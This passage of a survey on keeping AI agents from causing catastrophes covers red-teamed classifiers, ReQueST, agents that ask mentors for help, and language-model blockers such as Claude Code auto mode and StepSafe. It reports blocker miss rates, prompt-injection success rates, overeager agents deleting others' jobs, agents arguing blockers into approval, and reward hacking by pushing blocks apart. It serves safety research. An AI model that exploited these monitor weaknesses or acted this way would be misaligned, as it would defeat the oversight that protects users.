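- The researchers updated the classifier only once during the final round, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks.
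- The classifier may have learned to spot telltale signs of the attack tool instead of injuries in general. Redwood suspects that this accounts for much of the apparent improvement.
- The model was too small to learn everything in the data. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted passages as safe, though most of them contained injuries.

Redwood doesn't regard this as proof that the approach fails, because a better training process might have worked. A larger model would also understand more of what it reads. But the project is a reason not to treat the time a red team needs to find a failure as a measure of safety. At 26 minutes each, one contractor working full time would find about 370 gaps in a month. A reinforcement-learning agent can make millions of attempts in that time, and it repeats the ones that earn reward.

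### Teaching an agent about dangers it has only imagined

A red team needs people to think of the dangerous situation. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent situations and asked people only to judge them. Their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), trains a reward model, not a blocker, but it aims to teach the agent about a danger before the agent ever encounters it:

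1. Developers record behavior in the real environment and train a simulator on it. Given a state and an action, the simulator predicts what happens next.
2. A program searches the simulator for imagined behavior that would be informative for a person to judge.
3. A person rates the imagined behavior, and developers train the reward model on the ratings. They repeat the search and the ratings until the person is satisfied with the reward model's judgments.
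4. The agent plans its actions with the simulator and the reward model, and only then acts in the real environment.

In the second step, the program looks for a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

$J$ measures how informative the sequence would be, and $p$ is its probability according to the simulator. With a small $\lambda$, the program can generate strange scenes that a person can't make sense of, while with a large one it stays close to what usually happens and may never show anything dangerous.

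Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$. The first favors behavior on which several reward models disagree, and the second favors behavior unlike anything already rated. The third favors behavior that the reward model scores very highly, which exposes mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. For example, an email assistant's reward model might give a very high score to a message that offers every unhappy customer a full refund. The fourth favors behavior with the lowest scores, so that people rate plenty of dangerous behavior. In a car-racing game, removing the fourth version hurt the results most.

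ReQueST's clearest safety result comes from a simple navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. Methods that used feedback only on states the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

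However, the task was set up to favor ReQueST. The researchers wrote the rules of motion into the simulator by hand, and ReQueST could ask about any point on the map, so the simulator could not leave out the trap. A program also stood in for the human. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes did worse.

### ReQueST with real people in three dimensions

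*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method under harder conditions. The agent saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, and the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the agent had to avoid touching two red blocks.

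Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings, which the researchers used to train the simulator. Contractors then watched videos generated by the simulator and drew a curve for each showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, with negative values near an edge or a block. This took only 10 hours. They spent 8 on a first set of 500 curves, based on random actions, and 2 on another 200, based on behavior that the first reward model scored very high or very low.

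The agent planned by imagining 128 random sequences of 100 steps and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. It carried out the first 50 steps, then planned again.

In the arena with the open edge, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the size of the arena. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Afterwards it ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

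With the red blocks, the ordinary agent barely did the task. The distance between the blocks determined its reward, so it learned to push them apart, which kept the reward permanently high. Only the ReQueST agent, whose reward came from human judgments, could collect apples in this setting.

All of the unsafe acts during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The researchers hadn't tried hard to prevent these mistakes and expect that more careful people would make almost none. In a real kitchen or factory, contractors exploring this way would be the main source of danger. Recording people doing work they already do would at least add no new accidents.

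The style of feedback also mattered. When contractors could only mark moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent hardly ever ate more than one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of good moments. Imagined behavior can therefore include too few rare events, just as real behavior can, unless the program searches for them.

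### When the simulator leaves out the danger

A learned simulator can predict only what its training data supports. If that data includes no falls off the edge, the simulator might show the agent rolling on through midair. The contractors sometimes fell, so Rahtz and colleagues had to check whether those accidents were what made the agent safe.

They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and trained a new simulator on the rest. They also had contractors rate new imagined videos and trained new reward models on the ratings. The resulting agents were not significantly less safe, either at the edge or around the blocks. This is good evidence that ReQueST can teach an agent to avoid a danger absent from the simulator's training data.

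But the contractors could see the dangerous edge in the videos and gave low ratings for going near it, so the agent learned to keep its distance whether or not the simulator could depict a fall. The test would have turned out differently if the floor had contained an invisible weak spot, because safe recordings would not have shown it and nobody would have known to rate it badly.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that ReQueST depends to some extent on states that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor passes through no such state, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. For these cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the simulator on similar accidents with low stakes, such as dropping plastic cups, and hoping that it generalizes. They also assume that people can recognize unsafe states, which may not hold for future systems that tamper with their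 own controls in ways people can't detect.

Later work on learned simulators, often called world models, has tended to allow some accidents and train on them. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari shields learn which imagined futures are unsafe from violations the agent has actually committed. Their simulators are therefore trained on examples of common dangers, which ReQueST's safe recordings can't provide. Reddy and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the simulator is trained on both safe demonstrations and records of past failures. Even then, the simulator would have learned nothing about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

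## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that has seen no examples of a new kind of disaster might still notice that a situation is unlike any it has met before, then pause and ask a human what to do. The human would no longer have to watch every action, as they do in the first phase of HIRL, and could do other work until the agent asked a question.

A blocker could ask for help in the same way. A low score may mean that an action resembles many safe ones, or only that the blocker has never trained on anything like it. HIRL's blocker lets the action through in both cases.

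### Relying on a novelty detector

Asking for help works only if the system detects that a situation is new. Safety then depends on this novelty detector, much as it depended on the blocker in HIRL. False alarms are tolerable because an unnecessary question takes only a little of the human's time. But if the detector misses an unfamiliar danger, no human reviews the action.

Suppose an email assistant writes 1,000 emails a day, and ten of them are unlike any earlier ones. A detector that flags those ten and 40 ordinary emails cuts the human's reading by 95%. If the detector misses one unfamiliar email in 100, the assistant sends one unchecked about every ten days. Most of these missed emails will be harmless, but nobody has prepared the assistant to write them.

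Many detectors measure the agent's uncertainty. *When to ASK* (2026) describes an agent that adds up two kinds of uncertainty before each move, one from its lack of experience and one from inherently ambiguous situations. To estimate them, it runs its network several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs. If the total is high, the agent asks a language model for the next move. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same two kinds of uncertainty, but sets its thresholds from recent values and caps the total number of requests. Like the request limit in *ThriftyDAgger*, this cap suits efficient learning better than preventing catastrophes, because an agent that has used up its requests gets no help in the next emergency.

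An agent can also learn when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot exploring difficult terrain learns this from recorded data. Its training method lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in that data. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests AI agents that write software and database queries. After reinforcement learning on 120 tasks, an agent asked more of the necessary questions, and a larger share of the questions it asked were necessary. Training on database tasks also improved its judgment on software tasks, and vice versa.

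That reward was a version of the F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of necessary questions the agent asks and the share of its questions that are necessary. An agent that scores 90% on both gets 0.90. One that asks every necessary question and as many pointless ones gets 0.67, although it is safer. To prevent catastrophes, developers would need a reward that penalizes missing a necessary question far more than asking a pointless one.

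### Parenting

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, tested a simple rule for asking for help in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The agent's familiarity $f$ with its surroundings is the number of times it has already asked for help there. It asks with probability $p^f$, so it always asks the first time. After five questions, the chance of asking again is about 3% with $p = 0.5$ and about 95% with $p = 0.99$.

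When the agent asks, it proposes two actions. The human trainer, whom Frye and Feige call the parent, can pick one, accept either or reject both. If the parent rejects both, the agent proposes another pair. The agent then trains its policy directly to predict the parent's choices. In familiar surroundings it acts without asking, but it records some clips of its behavior for the parent to compare later.

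The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs per method.

| Method | Deaths before the best policy | Questions before acting | Comparisons afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from comparisons alone | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Asking, $p = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Asking, $p = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows used almost the same number of human answers. Giving those answers before the agent acted instead of afterward reduced deaths from 47 to 0.6.

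However, the cautious agent asked at most steps and reached the best policy before its questions became rare. Even if all 49 questions had come from the same surroundings, it would still have had a 61% chance of asking there again. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn quickly from answers, but weaker evidence that it can tell when to ask. With $p = 0.5$, the agent relied more on its own judgment and died 15 times. One likely reason is that an answer compares only two of the four possible moves, so the agent could still step into water with a move the parent had never judged.

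The parent in these experiments was a program that calculated the value of each action exactly. A person would sometimes prefer the wrong action, and the agent would carry it out and learn to repeat it. The grid world also made familiarity easy to measure, because the agent only had to look at the four neighboring squares, and any water it could step into was in one of them. For complex environments, Frye and Feige suggest a neural network that judges how new a situation is, which brings back the problem of relying on a learned detector.

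An agent that learns from a parent can become more skilled than the parent. Frye and Feige gradually lengthened the clips so the parent could see the benefits of a move that looked pointless by itself. In a plant-watering task, a parent whose own strategy watered about two plants per episode trained an agent that came close to the best possible result of more than five.

### How safe is an agent that asks less and less?

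Ideally, an agent would need less help as it learned and still stay safe. In a 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues analyze when this is possible. At each step $t$, the agent observes a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor. The mentor shows what they would do, whereas an overseer judges an action the agent proposes. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step.

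The agent's regret is how far its overall chance, the product of its payoffs, falls short of the mentor's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $T$ is the number of steps. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with a chance of 99% and the agent with a chance of 95%, the regret is 0.04. A careless mentor makes low regret easy to achieve and worth little.

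The agent never observes the payoffs, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent in situation $x$ copies what the mentor did in a similar situation $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. With $L = 0.5$ and a distance of 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

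### Why asking can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as runs get longer if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The range is divided into many equal sections, and in each one a coin flip decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises steadily to a small peak in the middle. The risk never jumps, so local generalization holds, but the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is perfectly safe in another.

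Suppose there are 100,000 sections and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps. It gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong at about 450,000 steps. With $L = 1$, a wrong action has an average 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-450{,}000/400{,}000}$, or 32%. If the run is 1,000 times as long, with 100 times as many questions and about 32 million sections, that chance falls to about 2%.

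The number of sections has to be larger than the number of questions, or the agent could ask in every section. It also has to be smaller than the number of steps, because with too many sections the peaks become so low that even constant mistakes do little harm.

### When asking works

In this construction, the mentor's policy has 100,000 unrelated parts, so nobody could learn it from a few answers. Plaut and colleagues' positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of policies with limited variety. One measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "approve discounts up to some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a 20% discount and refuses a 10% one. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the situations also come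 from distributions that aren't too concentrated. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the result requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

Their algorithm then combines an ordinary learning method with a check for novelty:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random, in proportion to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
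2. At random times, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. At other times, it looks for the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The comparison in step 3 has to involve the same action. If the assistant proposes to forward a message, it gains nothing from a similar case in which the mentor archived one.

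The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the novelty check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If one number describes each situation, the agent asks for help whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.0001 away. It makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most about 0.0001, so its regret is about 0.01. If ten numbers describe each situation, the answers are so spread out that the agent has to accept distances of up to 0.27. It then makes about two mistakes, each with a risk of up to about 0.27.

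In $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, revised in 2026, changes these rates to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. It compares the logarithms of the two chances, which makes little difference when the mentor is safe and the regret is small.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret, 2024 rates | Questions, 2024 rates | Regret, 2025 rates | Questions, 2025 rates |
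|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 373,000 | 0.18 | 178,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 534,000 |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks for help at more than half of all steps, and the guarantee still allows about an even chance of catastrophe. Longer runs improve the guarantee because the agent can ask more questions in total and require closer matches, but the improvement is extremely slow. With the 2024 rates, a run would need $10^{42}$ steps for regret in ten dimensions to fall to 0.01.

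These figures are upper limits on regret, and an agent could do much better in practice. The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that an agent can become both safer and more independent, which the impossibility result had seemed to rule out. It doesn't give developers a regret limit they can rely on for an email assistant, because describing the assistant's situations takes far more than ten numbers.

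### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

An assistant that never sends anything causes no leaks but is also no help, so it isn't enough to guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the theory to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions of regret judge an agent only by how well it acts in the states it has reached. Under those definitions, an agent that enters Hell in the "Heaven or Hell" problem counts as successful, because nothing it does afterward makes any difference. The new definition counts the reward the agent lost by entering Hell, which is almost all that was available.

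Plaut and colleagues build their result from methods that work when mistakes are harmless. They begin with an algorithm that receives the right answer at every step, and adapt it to learn from occasional questions. They then add the novelty check so that the algorithm avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

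This last result is surprising because avoiding disaster usually doesn't get a job done. It works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use payoffs that describe how actions lead from one state to the next. An agent that does well on those payoffs tends to end up in the same states as the mentor and earn similar rewards.

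The average shortfall per step shrinks at the same rate as the regret in the table, so this guarantee is also weak in high dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are "only barely sublinear" there, and suggest that existing records of the mentor's behavior could replace many of the agent's questions. They also note that the algorithm must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to a perfect novelty detector.

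### Agents that consider many possible worlds

Bayesian agents decide when to ask for help without measuring distances. They start with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as they observe more.

The agent in Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the behavior of an advisor who never takes an action that destroys long-term value. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it lets the advisor act. The agent can eventually do almost as well as the best policy even if the advisor isn't good at the task, as long as the advisor takes the best action with at least some small probability.

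Kosoy's bound on regret, as a share of the maximum reward, shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the bound on the number of delegated actions grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Reducing the regret bound tenfold requires the agent to plan 10,000 times further ahead, which also raises the bound on delegated actions tenfold. The regret bound also grows at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses.

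*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds, including every one a computer could simulate. The agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those worlds is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every policy has a worst case of zero reward.

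They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event $E$ that has not happened before. For every possible true world, the agent's collection also contains a twin that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever after. No observation can count against the twin before $E$ happens. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin in mind, causing $E$ always has a worst case of zero, so it does something else or asks. The chance that it never causes $E$ first is at least

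$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world and $c_E$ is how probable the twin is relative to it. The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even be able to recognize it at the time.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true world starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the twin is a thousandth as probable, limiting the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control would make the true world much more probable. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, such as the first email to a new customer, until the mentor has set a precedent. Nobody can run the general version of this agent because the calculations are intractable.

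| Work | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Similar situations have similar risks, and the mentor's policy is learnable | Nearly as good as the mentor, with ever rarer questions | Perfect distances, and weak rates in high dimensions |
| Kosoy | Finite states and hypotheses, one of them true, and an advisor who acts safely | Nearly optimal over long horizons, with few delegated actions | A short list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
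| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses | At least as good as the mentor in the long run, and probably never the first to cause a given event | Intractable calculations, and no limit on how long the learning takes |

All three approaches require less of the human than blocking does in one respect, because a mentor only has to act safely, while an overseer has to spot the danger in an agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions proposed by an agent is dangerous, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

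### Two situations that look alike

Suppose the mentor has shown the assistant how to send a contract to a Dr. Lee. The assistant now proposes to send a similar contract to a different Dr. Lee, who works for a competitor and whose email address differs by one letter. A detector that compares the text of emails treats the two cases as almost identical, so the assistant doesn't ask the mentor for help.

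Local generalization can technically hold in this example if $L$ is large enough. If the distance is 0.01 and copying the mentor's action turns a safe email into a certain catastrophe, $L$ must be at least 100. But the bound on regret is proportional to $L$. With $L = 100$, even the one-dimensional bound after a million steps rises from 0.01 to 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case from medicine, in which X-rays show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimeters, a description based only on size would violate their assumption. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs a detector that measures distances as if it did. So a person or a training process must already have captured the difference that matters.

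Plaut and colleagues also prove that without local generalization, catastrophe is almost unavoidable in the worst case, even if the mentor's policy is very simple. In their example, one action is right everywhere except in one narrow section, and any mistake is catastrophic. If there are 100,000 sections and the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps, it has at most a 10% chance of asking in the exceptional section. About ten situations will fall in that section, so the chance of catastrophe is roughly 90%.

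In principle, the Bayesian agents handle the two Dr. Lees better, because they don't assume that similar cases are equally safe. Kosoy's agent would delegate if it still considered it possible that the advisor would never write to the second address. Cohen and Hutter's agent would treat the first contract to that address as unprecedented. But no rule for asking can help if the agent's observations don't distinguish the two addresses.

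*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained agents notice a small but important change between training and testing. In its version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agents had learned to run right and often jumped over the coin. Whenever an agent asked for help, an expert agent trained on the test levels chose its next move.

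Asking for help always improved the results, but agents that asked when uncertain about their next action rarely asked when the misplaced coin appeared. They mostly asked at the far right wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better, presumably because some of the questions came early enough. Trinh and colleagues then trained a detector to recognize unusual observations. A version that used the agent's internal representation did about as well as random asking, and its questions showed no connection with the coin.

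To find out why, they trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. This would be impossible for situations nobody had foreseen, but it shows what information was available. The program that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. The agent apparently had no representation of the coin, since running right had been enough to earn the reward in training.

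The result is a serious problem for detectors that rely on the agent's own uncertainty, although a missed coin is harmless and other training methods might produce agents that represent more of what they see. An assistant that has never needed to distinguish between two Dr. Lees may not represent the one letter that differs between their addresses, and it will then be confident about the wrong one. Reading the raw input does not fully solve the problem, because the detector that Trinh and colleagues trained on raw images did only slightly better than those based on uncertainty. A fixed rule is safer when people can name the difference in advance. For example, a company could require the assistant to ask before sending any contract to an address it has never used, however familiar the email looks.

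## Blockers built from language models and overseers helped by AI

HIRL's blocker started with no knowledge of the world and recognized only dangers like those a human had already blocked. A language model has been trained on text about databases, backups and lawsuits, so it can recognize the danger of a command that would delete a customer database even if no agent has proposed such a command before. Developers can write rules describing what they want to stop, give the model those rules with each proposed action, and block any action the model flags.

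### What written rules save

Written rules can reduce the number of catastrophes a blocker needs to learn from almost to zero. That number is one term in the formula for human time, so nobody then has to watch thousands of safe actions to train the blocker. The rules can also cover actions no agent has tried yet. Months before letting its email assistant negotiate, for example, a company could forbid it to make promises about delivery dates.

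A language-model blocker can also generate reasons for blocking an action. The agent can use these reasons to find an acceptable alternative, and if the block was a mistake, a person can use them to see which rule the blocker misapplied.

Developers still have to test a blocker on tens of thousands of catastrophic actions, whether an agent proposed them or a person invented them, to establish that it has a very low miss rate.

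### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The blocker checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty written rules. Among other things, these rules forbid irreversibly destroying data, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and skipping review on shared systems.

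Many of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's records came from agents trying too hard to help. When one user said "cancel my job", the agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

The blocker reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the blocker into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, which could contain an attacker's instructions. Including all this material made the blocker worse at catching overeager actions. The blocker missed the fewest overeager actions when the user's messages were removed too, but it then stopped actions that users had plainly asked for.

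Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If that check flags the action, the model reasons about it and decides again.

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but it more than doubles the misses. HIRL's threshold involves the same tradeoff. A developer whose agent could destroy something irreplaceable might prefer the quick check alone. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

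In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the blocker recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A blocker can tell from general knowledge that overwriting history is destructive, but whether this user wanted it depends on facts that may not be in the conversation.

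After a block, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a human takes over. This limits the agent's search for the nearest unblocked strategy, but only attempts that the blocker recognized count toward these totals.

### How often people approve without looking

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests when Anthropic first described auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a figure of 97% and announced that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode from that August unless they had chosen another default. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do look closely at some decisions. But many avoid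 the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic tested how closely people pay attention to permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

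If people as inattentive as these testers had done the blocking in HIRL's first phase, they would have let most of the catastrophes through. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

The comparison probably understates how well people do on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose and did not know the study was measuring how they handled dangerous requests. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But a large difference would probably remain even if careful owners caught three times as many dangerous requests as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is reasonable if they review a few important changes closely instead of approving hundreds of small ones.

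Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks that got past the blocker, and then strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence than Redwood had for its injury classifier, because Anthropic could not have tuned the blocker to them.

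Another outside test used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded even without a blocker, so the test is weak evidence of what the blocker added. The effect of automatic review was clearer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without review and 5.8% with it.

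Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service. These are close to what HIRL calls catastrophic actions. For actions in this category, the blocker no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which caused most of the misses, but it still has to recognize the action.

### Learning when to ask and when to stop

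Auto mode either allows an action or blocks it. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to choose among three responses before each action: continue, ask for clarification, or stop. The right choice depends on how close the agent is to causing harm. If the email assistant attaches the payroll file to a draft, the overseer can still ask who the file is for, but it has to stop the assistant once the assistant proposes to send the file to a stranger.

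For each unsafe run in the training data, a language model marked the step where the risk first became visible, the step that broke a rule, and the last step at which an intervention could still prevent the harm. Training then scored the blocker's choices by stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
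| This action breaks a rule, but the harm can still be prevented later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rule already broken, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The blocker answers several times at the same step, and training compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Suppose the risk is visible and the blocker gives three answers, "ask", "stop" and "continue", with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1. The score for "ask" is 1.25 above the average of the other two, so training makes that answer more likely. Scoring a whole run at once would penalize correct decisions made before a later miss.

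The blocker also writes rules to reduce its false alarms. Each rule describes when something that looks like a violation is harmless, and is kept only if it clears at least half of a sample of past false alarms and none of a sample of similar real violations.

Gu and colleagues tested the result on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. In this table, a miss means the blocker did not intervene in time to prevent the harm.

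| Blocker | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before the training | 33.3% | 64.1% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

After training, the smaller StepSafe model judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of 327 pairs, up from 36.4% before training. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run on the same task. But the model still misses more than one unsafe run in five, so it can't enforce a ban on catastrophes. ShieldAgent misses far fewer, but it raises a false alarm in about two thirds of safe runs.

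These false-alarm rates look much worse than auto mode's 0.4%, partly because they are per run, while auto mode's rate is per action. At 0.4% per action, a run of 50 checked actions has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, which is close to the StepSafe figures. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests used different actions.

### Catching a bad action before the agent settles on it

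Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but a blocker usually sees only the final action. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to state their current best answer at the start of their reasoning and again whenever it changed, with a marker before each answer. An overseer can read these candidate actions while the model is still reasoning.

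One experiment used Hazardworld, a grid in which an agent has to reach objects while obeying an instruction, such as to stay at least one square away from lava. The overseer kept a record of the latest safe action the agent had considered. If the agent settled on an unsafe action, the overseer executed the recorded one instead. This recovered a safe action in 80% of these cases and raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. It also partly solves the problem of what to do instead of a blocked action, because the replacement is one the agent itself considered.

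However, the overseer in this result was a program with fixed rules. Language models had trouble identifying unsafe moves in the same grid, at least when they had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without reasoning first. Even a model that knows what lava does will struggle to identify unsafe moves if it misjudges where the lava is. The program was almost perfect because every hazard in the grid had an exact location, unlike hazards such as an insulting email.

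### When people can't tell which actions are dangerous

People still write the rules for a language-model blocker and decide whether its judgments are right. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling to help people who can't do this alone. Developers would train assistants from human judgments, as they do the main agent, and people would use those assistants to evaluate the agent. Someone judging a new computer chip, for example, could have one assistant estimate its heat output and another look for security flaws. Other assistants could help people train these assistants.

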